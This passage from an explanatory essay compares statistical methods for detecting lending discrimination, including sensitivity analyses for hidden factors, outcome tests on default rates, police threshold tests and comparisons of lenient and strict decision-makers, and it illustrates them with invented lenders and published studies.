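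At lender A, 1,000 random pairs would include about 320 in which the lender refused only the Blue person and 120 in which it refused only the Green person. A hidden factor would need a Γ of 320/120, or about 2.7, to explain this difference. Low reserves are exactly that strong a factor, because the odds of being Blue are 2 among applicants with low reserves (400 Blue, 200 Green) and 0.75 among everyone else (600 Blue, 800 Green), and 2 divided by 0.75 is about 2.7. Once the auditor allows for chance, a Γ of about 2.2 is enough to make the result no longer statistically significant.

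The method assumes the worst case, in which the hidden factor decides almost every refusal. That is true of reserves at lender A, but most real factors are weaker and would have to differ more between the groups to explain the disparity. An odds ratio is also hard to relate to anything a loan officer would recognise. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) criticises a more recent method for restricting the same kind of ratio, and proposes modelling the hidden factor explicitly. Jung and colleagues did something similar for police stops, adapting a 1983 method by Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin in which the analyst invents a yes-or-no factor and specifies its effects.

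### Oster's comparison with the recorded controls

Emily Oster's method estimates what would happen if the hidden factors behaved like the recorded ones. The auditor runs a short regression with few controls and a long one with all of them. If the gap shrinks a lot between the two, further controls might shrink it more. How much more depends on how much of the lender's decisions is still unexplained. R², the share of the variation in decisions that a regression accounts for, measures this. The approximate formula is:

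b\* = b(long) + d × [b(long) − b(short)] × [R²(max) − R²(long)] / [R²(long) − R²(short)]

Here b\* is the gap that would remain after allowing for hidden factors. The auditor has to supply two numbers, R²(max) and d. R²(max) is the R² that the regression would reach with every relevant factor included, and Oster suggests setting it to 1.3 times the R² of the long regression. The number d measures how closely the hidden factors are related to group membership compared with the recorded ones, and a value of 1 means equally closely.

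The choice of R²(max) can change the estimate a great deal. When Giacoletti and colleagues applied the method to the month-end narrowing of the racial gap, with d set to 1, their estimate stayed at about 2.4 points with an R²(max) of 0.475 but fell to 1.3 points with an R²(max) of 0.75.

### Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a method in 2020 that describes a hidden factor by two shares, each between 0 and 1. Call them r(D) and r(G). The first is the share of the remaining variation in refusals that the factor explains, after the recorded controls and group membership have explained what they can. The second is the share of the remaining variation in group membership that it explains. The factor can account for the whole gap if:

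r(D) × r(G) / (1 − r(G)) ≥ f²

The right-hand side comes from the data. If p is the share of the remaining variation in refusals that group membership explains, f² is p / (1 − p). The *robustness value* (RV) is the strength at which a factor with equal shares would just erase the gap:

RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

At lender A, group membership explains 4.8 percent of the variation in refusals, so f² is 0.05 and the robustness value is 20 percent. A hidden factor that explains less than 20 percent of the variation in both refusals and group membership can't erase the gap, and one that explains more than 20 percent of both can. Low reserves explain all of the variation in refusals but only 4.8 percent of the variation in group membership. They erase the gap because 1 × 0.048 / 0.952 is 0.05, which equals f². An auditor who dismissed reserves because 4.8 is less than 20 would wrongly accuse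 lender A of discrimination.

The formula assumes a linear regression and gives the size of the bias but not its direction. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022) adapts both approaches, the one based on regression coefficients and the one based on R², to studies that estimate how much of a disparity between groups would remain if a factor such as education were equal across them.

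### The test on expanded mortgage data

To judge whether a robustness value of 3 percent is high or low, auditors usually use *benchmarking*. They measure the strength of a recorded factor on the same scale and ask whether a hidden factor could plausibly be stronger.

In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, OCC economists Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) did this with HMDA data for 2018 and 2019. Their main sample contained 4.1 million applications for standard 30-year loans to buy a single-family home. They controlled for credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, each in narrow bands. They then supposed that a hidden factor improved predictions of both the outcome and group membership as much as credit score did, and repeated the test with factors two and three times as strong.

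The table compares each group with non-Hispanic White applicants. Interest rates are in basis points, and a negative figure means the group paid less.

| Group | Refusal gap (points) | RV | Strongest tested factor the refusal gap survives | Interest rate gap | RV | Strongest tested factor the rate gap survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.2 | 2.90% | 1 × credit score | 0.2 | 0.06% | None |
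| Hispanic | 2.0 | 2.29% | 1 × credit score | 9.9 | 4.71% | 1 × credit score |
| Asian | 2.7 | 2.93% | 3 × credit score | −10.4 | 4.65% | 3 × credit score |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2.7 | 0.40% | 2 × credit score | 2.8 | 0.17% | None |

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev conclude that omitted factors as predictive as the credit score can explain some of the pricing gaps but not the approval gaps. The pricing and approval results differ less than this suggests. Such factors could easily explain the pricing gap for Black borrowers because it was only 0.2 basis points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could not explain the much larger pricing gap for Hispanic borrowers, although that gap may partly reflect differences in upfront fees.

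Robustness values also can't be compared between groups of different sizes. Asian applicants and Pacific Islander applicants each had a 2.7-point refusal gap, but the robustness value for Pacific Islanders was only about a seventh as large. It was smaller because few applicants are Pacific Islanders, so being one explains little of the overall variation in refusals. The credit score also explains very little of who belongs to such a small group, which is why the gap remained even after allowing for a hidden factor twice as strong as the credit score.

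### Why the result depends on the benchmark

The credit score is a demanding benchmark because it strongly affects refusals. The loan-to-value ratio was much more weakly related to refusals in the same data, so a gap that remained after accounting for a hidden factor as strong as that ratio would be less convincing. A benchmark's measured strength also depends on the other controls, since the method counts only what the benchmark adds to them.

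A hidden factor may not resemble any recorded one. Suppose a missing document raises the chance of refusal by 80 percentage points. If Black applicants were only 4 points more likely to be missing it, that could produce the 3.2-point gap for Black applicants. Such a factor would be only weakly related to race but would affect refusals much more than most credit scores do. Several modest factors, such as reserves, job history and documentation, could also be stronger together than the credit score.

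Oster's method gives a less reassuring result for the same loans. The gap for Black applicants was 8.4 points without controls, with an R² of 0.01. It fell to 3.2 points with every combination of the controls, and R² rose to 0.25. With d equal to 1 and R²(max) at 1.3 times 0.25, the formula gives a remaining gap of 1.6 points. The gap disappears if R²(max) is about 0.40.

One more regression provides a partial check on that calculation. When Lewis-Faupel and Tenev added a separate term for each lender, R² rose to 0.34. Oster's formula would have predicted a gap of about 1.25 points at that level, but the actual gap was 2.7. The choice of lender helped explain refusals but was less closely tied to race than the credit factors were. The formula allows too much for the remaining hidden factors if they are like the lender terms, but its allowance may be about right if they are more like credit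 scores.

### Fitting this with the evidence for hidden factors

Results from the race-blind underwriting software suggested that unrecorded factors explain some of the remaining refusals of Black applicants. This is compatible with the sensitivity analysis, which tested whether a factor as strong as the credit score could erase the *whole* gap. A factor too weak to do that can still explain most of the gap.

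Lewis-Faupel and Tenev report that, for Hispanic applicants, a factor as strong as the credit score would explain 4.52 percent of the remaining variation in refusals and 0.74 percent of the remaining variation in who is Hispanic. According to Cinelli and Hazlett's formula, such a factor would account for about 79 percent of the 2-point gap, leaving 0.4 points. The finding that it "cannot explain" the gap is therefore correct in the sense that it would not explain the whole gap, but readers could easily take it to mean that the factor would explain little of it.

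Lewis-Faupel and Tenev suggest that the gaps they found set an upper limit on the effect of discrimination across the market, but they don't claim to have measured discrimination. Even the upper limit requires assumptions, because hidden factors and unequal help from loan officers can also conceal discrimination.

### Bounds for machine-learning audits

Researchers who audit automated decisions have built similar methods. Many of these methods produce *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that a fairness measure could take given the data and an assumed limit on the hidden factor. If the bounds for two groups overlap, the auditor can't say which group fared worse.

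Byun, Sam, and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, studied who received Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19. Among patients who would have died without the drug, they wanted to compare the share treated between groups. Nobody can identify these patients once treatment begins, so the researchers estimated the risk of death from records made before the drug was available. They assumed that, for patients with the same recorded characteristics, the risk without treatment stayed the same afterwards.

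Some bounds need no limit on the hidden factor. If 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50, at least 40 and at most 50 of the 90 must have received the drug. But few COVID-19 outpatients die, and without a limit the real data were compatible with almost any treatment rate. The researchers therefore introduced γ, which caps the ratio between the treatment rates of patients who would survive untreated and those who would die, among people with the same recorded characteristics. If t is the share treated and m is the share who would die, the treatment rate among those who would die lies between:

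t / [m + γ(1 − m)] and t / [m + (1 − m)/γ]

For example, if doctors treat 10 percent of patients and 1 percent would die untreated, a γ of 1.11 gives bounds of 9.0 and 11.1 percent, and a γ of 2 gives bounds of 5 and 20 percent.

In the real data, Black patients who would have died were less likely to receive the drug than comparable White patients as long as γ was no more than 1.11. For the comparison with Asian patients, the result held up to 1.21. Byun and colleagues calculated a benchmark value of 1.09 for diabetes and concluded that only a hidden factor more influential than diabetes could explain the disparities. For Black and White patients, the limit of 1.11 is barely above that benchmark. Comparing the two values is also informal, because the diabetes value measures how one diagnosis affects treatment, while γ covers all hidden differences between patients who would die and those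 who would live.

A mortgage auditor would struggle to copy this design. Applicants can default only if they are approved, so the equivalent of the period before the drug would be a period when a lender approved everyone.

In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) studied models trained to be fair. They divided the gap between groups into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect through factors such as criminal history, and a spurious part from shared background causes. In simulated data with a hidden factor, a model trained to remove all three while ignoring that factor still had an average direct effect of 0.05 to 0.06, where zero would be fair. For an ordinary model, the bounds on the direct effect were 0.06 to 0.14. Training on the worst case within the bounds reduced the direct effect to between 0.00 and 0.01. These bounds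 contain the true effect only if the analyst assumes a hidden factor at least as strong as the real one.

Errors in the data can distort measurements of discrimination as much as hidden factors can. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. They looked for three problems: outcomes that are poor proxies for what matters, people missing from the data, and other policies that affect outcomes, such as the interest rate a bank sets after approving a loan. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about three-fifths had all three.

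In one test, the researchers trained a model on census data to have equal error rates in both groups (equalized odds). They then allowed for up to 5 percent of outcomes being wrong and up to 5 percent of the population being missing. The upper bound on the difference in error rates rose to the maximum possible, so the audit could no longer rule out extreme unfairness. This is a worst case, and knowing where the errors came from could lower the bound. Across the datasets, the most robust measure was the difference in approval rates, which doesn't depend on recorded outcomes. But that is the raw gap an audit starts with, and it can't distinguish lender A from lender B.

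A finding of discrimination can hold under stronger hidden factors when the discrimination is severe. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 credit applicants and added direct discrimination against women. Their model approved 45 percent of men and 16 percent of women. They measured the share of predictions that would change if gender acted only through forbidden routes, and allowed at most 5 percent. The share was 43 percent, and its lower confidence bound was still about 21 percent under the strongest hidden factor they tried.

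The same verdict reversed when they left the arrow from gender to the decision out of the causal diagram, which shows which factors affect which. The measure fell from 43 percent to 1.2 percent, and the audit missed the discrimination. A sensitivity analysis tests only the assumptions the auditor chooses to vary.

### Who decides what is plausible

One objection is that the strength of the hidden factor is a matter of judgement, so a lender can always propose a stronger one and a critic can always call it implausible. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) accepts that choosing plausible strengths is the main difficulty. It recommends using recorded factors as benchmarks, because people who can't defend an absolute number may still have grounds to say that a hidden factor is no stronger than a recorded one.

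Some researchers avoid using a strength parameter. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use the data to find a set of possible causal diagrams, discard those that contradict what experts know, and calculate a range for the fairness measure across the rest. They applied this method to COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and found that African-American defendants' scores were higher partly because of background causes associated with race. But someone still has to decide which diagrams to discard. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) found in experiments on simulated data that different assumptions about the diagram led to different conclusions about the same kind of model.

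Anyone who reads the racial gap in an ordinary regression as discrimination is also making a judgement about hidden factors. They are assuming that these factors have no net effect, which is usually harder to defend than a stated range. The main danger is that an auditor picks a benchmark for the hidden factors' strength after seeing which one gives the desired answer. Choosing the benchmark beforehand and publishing results for a range of strengths makes this harder.

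The auditor can also replace some of the judgement with data. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) describes a hidden factor by its effect on heart health and by how much more common it is in one group, and compares both numbers with those for recorded factors. If a lender blames a gap on reserves, a regulator could estimate the equivalent numbers from a random sample of the lender's files. If low reserves raised the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points and were 5 points more common among Black applicants with the same recorded factors, they would explain 1 point of the gap, and the lender would have to explain the rest some other way.

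## Comparing default rates among approved borrowers

A benchmark test can go wrong whenever the lender knew something the auditor doesn't. Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which seems to avoid this problem. The auditor compares default rates among approved borrowers in each group, and treats a lower rate in one group as a sign that the lender held that group to a stricter standard. For example, the invented lender B has a double standard and approves only the safest Blue applicants, so its Blue borrowers should default less often than its Green ones.

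The auditor can use this test without knowing how the lender judged each applicant or having outcomes for refused applicants, which nobody has. Tootell, one of the Boston Fed researchers, explained in 1993 that supporters of the test assume a lender interested only in profit will use every factor it can see, including those missing from the auditor's data, and will apply the same risk cutoff to each group. Default rates should then be equal across groups.

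### The test on the invented lenders

An outcome test gives the right verdict on two of the four invented lenders.

| Lender | Default rate, Green | Default rate, Blue | Verdict from the outcome test | Truth | Risk of the riskiest people approved, Green / Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5% | 3.5% | No discrimination | No discrimination | 8% / 8% |
| B | 3.5% | 2.0% | Double standard | Double standard | 8% / 2% |
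| C | 3.5% | 3.5% | No discrimination | Refuses qualified Blue applicants at random | 8% / 8% |
| D | 3.5% | 2.5% | Double standard | No discrimination | 8% / 8% |

Lender D applies one rule to everyone, but only 50 of its 600 Blue borrowers have middling reserves, compared with 200 of its 800 Green borrowers. A smaller share of Blue borrowers is close to the threshold, so their average default rate is lower. Becker's argument, however, is about the *marginal applicant*, someone the lender only just approved or only just refused. At lender D, marginal borrowers in both groups have an 8 percent risk of default. The auditor sees only averages, which depend mostly on people far from the threshold. Average outcomes can therefore differ between groups even when the lender applies the same threshold to both, a problem known as *infra-marginality*.

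Comparing default rates among marginal borrowers would still detect discrimination by lender B without wrongly flagging lender D. Ordinary loan records do not show who was marginal, but researchers can sometimes work it out when cases are randomly assigned to stricter or more lenient decision-makers. Even then, the comparison would miss discrimination by lender C, because lender C turns away safe and risky Blue applicants alike.

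### Default rates in the argument over Boston

In January 1993, Peter Brimelow and Leslie Spencer argued in *Forbes* that the Boston Fed's own data disproved its finding. The study's table of foreclosure rates in Boston neighbourhoods showed similar rates in White and minority areas. Becker made a related argument in *Business Week* that April. Yinger's *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination* quotes him as writing that default rates on loans from discriminatory banks to Black and Hispanic borrowers "should be lower, not higher". Browne and Tootell called this the most persistent criticism.

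The foreclosure table was poor evidence because it described neighbourhoods rather than borrowers and did not give the owners' race. More than half of the Black and Hispanic applicants in the Boston study planned to buy in mostly White areas. The table also included some cases in which one person owned several properties.

Browne and Tootell used a hypothetical example to show that the argument would fail even with better data. In their example, a lender accepts White applicants with a default risk of up to 5 percent, but minority applicants only up to 4 percent. The table gives the percentage of applicants at each level of risk, first if minority applicants have the same risks as White applicants and then if they have higher risks.

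| Risk of default | White | Minority, same risks | Minority, higher risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 1–2% | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| 2–3% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 3–4% | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 4–5% | 15 | 15 (refused) | 15 (refused) |
| Over 5% | 10 (refused) | 10 (refused) | 15 (refused) |
| **Default rate among approved** | **2.3%** | **1.8%** | **2.4%** |

If risks are the same in both groups, the outcome test works because minority borrowers default less often. If minority applicants have higher risks, approved minority borrowers default more often than approved White borrowers, and an auditor would wrongly clear the lender. The double standard still reduces minority defaults in the last column. Their default rate is 2.4 percent and would have been 2.8 percent under the White rule, but the auditor cannot observe the second rate.

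The test therefore assumes that creditworthiness has the same distribution in both groups, at least among people who meet the White standard. This was not true in Boston, where Tootell ranked applicants by expected risk and found a much larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of White applicants at the risky end.

Browne and Tootell identified two further assumptions. One is that lenders discriminate by setting a higher threshold. Loan officers who dislike a group, or who misread how its members speak or dress, may instead refuse people at every level of risk, as lender C does. Browne and Tootell thought random acts of prejudice could plausibly explain a gap the size of Boston's. Tootell gave the example of redlining, in which lenders avoid minority neighbourhoods. A lender could refuse safe applicants there while its minority and White borrowers elsewhere defaulted equally often.

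The other assumption is that lenders know fairly precisely what leads to default. Suppose a lender requires five years in the same job for Blue applicants but only two for Green applicants, and time in a job does not predict default. This double standard would not affect the default rates. Browne and Tootell noted that most lenders at the time did not track the causes of default, because home loans seemed so safe.

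### The study of FHA loans

Some economists tried to account for unequal risks by comparing borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, did this with loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that serves relatively risky borrowers. More than 80 percent of the loans they studied exceeded 95 percent of the home's value.

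They reason that, among applicants who look the same in the researcher's data, a lender refuses those who are weakest on the factors only the lender can see. If the lender sets a higher bar for Black applicants, the ones it approves must be stronger on those factors and should default less often than White borrowers who look the same in the data.

Discrimination should make Black FHA borrowers safer on average, because biased lenders refuse the weakest applicants. They also push some people who qualify for an ordinary loan into the FHA programme, where they are among the safest borrowers. Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, illustrated this with invented credit scores. Raising the minimum scores for both FHA and ordinary loans by five points for minority applicants lifted the average score of minority FHA borrowers from 32 to 45. But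 the White average was 47, so comparing averages would still not have revealed the discrimination.

Berkovec and colleagues used nearly 220,000 loans from 1987 to 1989 and followed them until early 1993. They counted a loan as defaulted if the lender foreclosed or the borrower gave up the home to avoid foreclosure. Their equations contained about 100 variables, including the loan-to-value ratio, debts, income, liquid assets, family size and neighbourhood conditions.

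Among the 1987 loans, 9.0 percent of Black borrowers and 4.3 percent of White borrowers defaulted. The controls explained about half of the difference, leaving roughly 2 percentage points. Black borrowers also defaulted more often than comparable White borrowers in the other two years, while no other group differed consistently from White borrowers. Berkovec and colleagues concluded that the data did not support a finding of widespread racial bias.

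The data did not adequately measure credit history, which had mattered a great deal in Boston. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that this could have inflated the coefficient for Black borrowers by as much as 40 percent, which was not enough to reverse the result. They also warned that their test could not detect every kind of discrimination. Newspapers were less careful, and Yinger cites an Associated Press story from January 1995 with the headline "Banks Aren't Biased, New Study Suggests". Glenn Canner, one of the researchers, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would be unfair to say the study proved that banks aren't biased.

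### Hidden factors that conceal discrimination

*Cityscape*, the US housing department's journal, published the study in 1996 alongside critiques from three economists. Much of the argument was about what default rates would look like if lenders were fair. Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996) replied in *Response to Critiques* that fair lending would lead to equal default rates among borrowers with the same recorded characteristics only if two assumptions held. Neither the hidden factors that lenders use nor the causes of default that lenders cannot see could differ by race.

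Ross (1996), in *Flaws in the Use of Loan Defaults To Test for Mortgage Lending Discrimination*, showed that the first assumption conflicts with a popular explanation of the Boston results. Suppose Boston lenders were not prejudiced and refused more Black and Hispanic applicants because of weaknesses missing from the data. The Black and Hispanic applicants they approved would also tend to be weaker on the missing factors, so they should default more often than similar White borrowers. Equal default rates would then point towards discrimination. Anyone who uses hidden factors to explain the Boston gap therefore cannot also assume that fair lending would produce equal default rates.

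The second assumption is just as doubtful. Yinger gave the example that a lender cannot see whether a borrower has relatives who can help with the payments in a bad month. If Black borrowers have such help less often, they may default more often even if the lender holds them to a higher standard.

A lender that notices the pattern has a financial reason to hold Black applicants to a higher standard, which is statistical discrimination. Ross calculated that comparing default rates could still miss it. Suppose the lender raises the standard for Black applicants just enough to offset the extra risk of a marginal Black applicant. Most approved Black borrowers were already well above the old standard, so the group's average quality rises by less than the standard does. Black borrowers would still default more often, so an auditor comparing default rates would see no sign of the higher standard.

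Berkovec and colleagues agreed that hidden factors could have affected their result, but replied that such factors could also bias studies of approvals, in the opposite direction. If Black applicants are weaker on a factor missing from the data, a benchmark test exaggerates discrimination and an outcome test understates it. They thought it inconsistent to reject only one of the two methods. Because the biases run in opposite directions, researchers have since used approval and default rates together.

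In *Rejoinder to Berkovec, Canner, Gabriel, and Hannan* (1996), the critics Ross, Galster and Yinger accepted the point for factors that the lender knew about, but argued that a factor also hidden from the lender, such as a later job loss, distorts only the outcome test. They were right, and this makes the outcome test's hidden-factor problem the harder one to solve. An auditor can ask lenders what they looked at, as the Boston researchers did, but lenders cannot list everything that later happened to their borrowers.

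Yezer (1996) objected that the critics had little hard evidence of how much these flaws mattered, and added that anyone who found such evidence could use it to correct the estimates. Both sides accepted the narrower conclusion that any discrimination was not strong enough to outweigh the other reasons why Black borrowers defaulted more often. Discrimination could still be substantial. In the last column of Browne and Tootell's example, 15 percent of minority applicants miss out on loans because of the double standard, yet minority borrowers still default more often than White ones.

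### Why complete data would not help

Galster found that the version of the test with controls can detect discrimination only if some of the lender's information is missing from the data. Suppose an auditor of lender B obtains the reserves column and compares borrowers with the same reserves. Blue and Green borrowers with high reserves both default 2 percent of the time. Lender B refused all Blue applicants with middling reserves, so there are none to compare with the Green borrowers. The gap in default rates disappears, and the auditor misses a double standard that the cruder comparison had revealed.

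If too much information is missing, however, the auditor cannot tell whether a gap in default rates comes from the lender's standards or from differences between the applicants. The test therefore needs hidden factors that matter to the lender but do not otherwise differ between the groups. The auditor cannot check that the factors meet these conditions, because they are hidden.

Berkovec and colleagues called the objection true but irrelevant, because with complete data a researcher could look up the riskiest borrower the lender accepted from each group. They added that no model came close to predicting every lending decision, so important factors must be missing. Ross and colleagues replied that decisions can be unpredictable for other reasons, such as differences between loan officers, even when the data on borrowers are complete. Looking up the thresholds would work at lender B, whose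 rule is perfectly consistent, but it would be much harder at a real lender whose officers disagree. An auditor with such complete files could run a benchmark test instead.

### Foreclosures, losses and profits

Default rates can also depend on how lenders treat borrowers who miss payments. The FHA study counted foreclosures and similar outcomes as defaults, but a lender can offer a struggling borrower a new payment schedule instead. Yinger argued that if lenders were more patient with White borrowers, fewer of those borrowers' missed payments would be recorded as defaults. Discrimination could then explain part of the higher default rate among Black borrowers.

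Berkovec and colleagues tested indirectly whether lenders foreclosed sooner on Black borrowers. If lenders foreclosed on White borrowers only in hopeless cases, they should lose more on those foreclosures, but losses were higher on loans to Black borrowers. Ross was not convinced, because the comparison controlled only for what lenders knew when they approved the loans. If Black borrowers suffered worse setbacks afterwards, losses on their loans could be higher even if lenders foreclosed on them sooner.

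Default rates also matter to a lender only through their effect on profit. Tootell set out a simple model in which a lender chooses between a mortgage and a safe investment. Let m be the mortgage rate, s the safe rate and L the share of the loan that the lender loses if the borrower defaults. The mortgage is worth making if the probability of default is below:

(m − s) / (m + L)

With a mortgage rate of 8 percent, a safe rate of 7 percent and a loss of 20 percent on default, the highest default risk worth accepting is 3.6 percent. If the loss is 40 percent, that limit falls to 2.1 percent. A lender that cares only about money will therefore accept different default risks on different loans. For this reason alone, default rates can differ between groups if one group tends to buy homes that are harder to resell.

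Default is a poor measure of profit when someone else guarantees the loan. If the guarantor repays the lender in full, including the interest, the formula no longer sets a limit. The lender then has little reason to equalise the default risk of marginal borrowers, as with loans sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. FHA insurance covers most of a lender's loss, so this problem applies to the loans that Berkovec and colleagues studied. Yinger notes that Becker's column also treated profit and default as interchangeable, first arguing that discrimination would make minority loans more profitable and then moving on to default rates.

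### Borrowing a repair from the police

Researchers have widely used outcome tests to study police searches, and have tried to deal with infra-marginality. These tests compare *hit rates*, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion than they require for White drivers, searches of Black drivers should succeed less often, so a lower hit rate for Black drivers suggests discrimination.

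*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example of how this kind of comparison can fail. Suppose that White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. The hit rate is 75 percent for White drivers and 50 percent for Black drivers, even though officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

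In 2001, John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd argued that drivers' behaviour would remove such differences. In their model, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of getting caught, and officers weigh the benefit of finding it against the burden of searching. If one kind of driver carried contraband more often, officers would search that kind more, and those drivers would respond by carrying less. In equilibrium, the average hit rate equals the threshold for searching, so the auditor can compare averages.

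The conclusion depends on drivers responding in this way. As Simoiu and colleagues report, Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer objected that the model requires drivers and officers to be rational, and drivers to know exactly how likely officers are to search them. The model is even harder to apply to mortgages, since few people default because they have calculated how closely lenders examine borrowers like them.

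Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang proposed using the officers' race instead. They argued that if officers are not prejudiced, White and Black officers should have the same ranking of driver groups by search rate, and the same ranking by hit rate. The test avoids infra-marginality in some cases, but it cannot detect a prejudice that officers of all races share.

### Estimating the thresholds directly

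The *threshold test* that Simoiu and colleagues developed tries to estimate the double standard itself. It assumes that each decision happens as follows:

1. An officer stops a driver and judges the chance, p, that the driver has contraband. The values of p follow a particular distribution for each race in each police department.
2. The officer searches the driver if p is at or above a threshold, t, which may depend on the driver's race and the department.
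3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is therefore the share of drivers whose p is above t, and the hit rate is the average p among them. A computer looks for the distributions and thresholds that best fit both rates. The spread of p includes the effects of factors that the officer saw and the auditor did not, so the auditor does not need to list them.

The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

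| Drivers | Share searched | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and White drivers are close, but the estimated thresholds suggest that officers searched Black drivers on about half as much suspicion as White drivers. For Asian drivers, the hit rate suggests discrimination, but the estimated threshold is close to the one for White drivers.

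In Raleigh, the two methods gave opposite answers. Searches found contraband on 16 percent of the Black drivers searched and 13 percent of the White drivers, so an ordinary outcome test suggests bias against White drivers. The threshold test estimated that police searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for White drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the hit rates were misleading because more of the Black drivers whom police stopped were obvious cases. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of White drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband.

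### Why the assumed distributions matter

The threshold test has to supplement the data with assumptions. For each race in each department, the auditor sees two numbers, the search rate and the hit rate, but the model has three unknowns: the threshold, and the average and spread of p. With four groups and 100 departments, that makes 800 observations and 1,200 unknowns. Without the assumptions, many different sets of thresholds would fit the data equally well.

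Simoiu and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They also assume that a curve's average and spread each combine one effect for race and one for the department, so after suitable rescaling, Black drivers differ from White drivers in the same way in every department. This reduces the number of unknowns to 606.

These restrictions can determine which group appears to face discrimination. In one of the researchers' illustrations, officers search 71 percent of red drivers with a hit rate of 39 percent, and 64 percent of blue drivers with a hit rate of 44 percent. One pair of beta curves produces these figures with thresholds of 30 percent for red drivers and 35 percent for blue drivers, which means discrimination against red drivers. Another pair produces the same figures with thresholds of 30 and 25 percent, which means discrimination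 against blue drivers. The conclusion therefore depends on assuming both beta curves and that racial differences follow the same pattern across departments.

The same ambiguity affects the outcome test's success with lender B. A hypothetical lender F has 600 Blue applicants with high reserves, none with middling reserves and 400 with low reserves. It applies the Green rule to everyone, approves 60 percent of Blue applicants and sees 2 percent of them default. Lender B has the same figures but applies a double standard. To tell the two lenders apart, an auditor would have to judge whether a Blue population could plausibly include no one with middling reserves.

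Simoiu and colleagues checked their model in several ways. It reproduced the search rates almost perfectly and the hit rates to within about 3 percentage points on average. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, they found only small differences in thresholds, as expected. The racial gap also remained when they kept only searches based on probable cause, which require stronger evidence. These results make the North Carolina finding more credible, but they cannot rule out every other set of curves that would fit the data.

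Thresholds can also differ for legitimate reasons. Officers might search on weaker suspicion when they expect cocaine instead of marijuana, and the data did not record what they expected to find. If the suspected drug differed by race, the test could indicate a double standard even if officers applied the same threshold to everyone suspected of the same offence.

Simoiu and colleagues suggest using the test for lending too, with lenders in place of police departments. But mortgage applicants choose where to apply, so the difference between Black and White applicants may vary between lenders in ways the model does not allow. The test also could not tell lender A from lender C, because it uses only approval and default rates, which are identical for the two.

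## Using randomly assigned decision-makers to recover missing outcomes

An auditor doesn't have to assume risk distributions, as the threshold test does, if several people decided on similar applications and some were stricter than others. Many courts create this situation by assigning judges to cases on a rota. A lender does the same if it passes each application to whichever loan officer is free.

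### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Lender A does not know whether the 200 Green and 400 Blue people it refused would have repaid. This selective labels problem is harder to fix than a missing column, because a regulator can order a lender to hand over bank statements but not the repayment history of a loan that the lender never made.

Researchers have mostly studied the problem in US bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant at home may miss a court date or commit a new crime, and researchers call either one *pretrial misconduct*. A defendant in jail can do neither, so nobody learns what that person would have done. Release corresponds to approving a loan, and misconduct to default.

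### Comparing a lenient officer with a strict one

Suppose that lenders A and B each have two loan officers, one lenient and one strict, and assign every application to one of them at random. Each officer receives 1,000 applications from each group, with the usual mix of reserves. The lenient officer follows the lender's usual rule. The strict officer follows it too, but refuses another 50 people in each group, all among the riskiest applicants the lenient officer would approve.

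| Lender and group | Lenient officer: approved / defaults | Strict officer: approved / defaults | Difference | Default rate at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, Green | 800 / 28 | 750 / 24 | 50 / 4 | 8% |
| A, Blue | 600 / 21 | 550 / 17 | 50 / 4 | 8% |
| B, Blue | 600 / 12 | 550 / 11 | 50 / 1 | 2% |

The auditor calculates the last column by subtraction:

default rate at the margin = (lenient officer's defaults − strict officer's defaults) / (lenient officer's approvals − strict officer's approvals)

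Random assignment gives both officers similar applicants, even in their reserves, which the auditor cannot see. The extra defaults must therefore come from the 50 people the officers disagreed about. These marginal borrowers are equally risky in both groups at lender A, but at lender B the marginal Blue borrowers are much safer, which shows that lender B holds Blue applicants to a stricter standard. The comparison also avoids infra-marginality, because borrowers far from the threshold cancel out.

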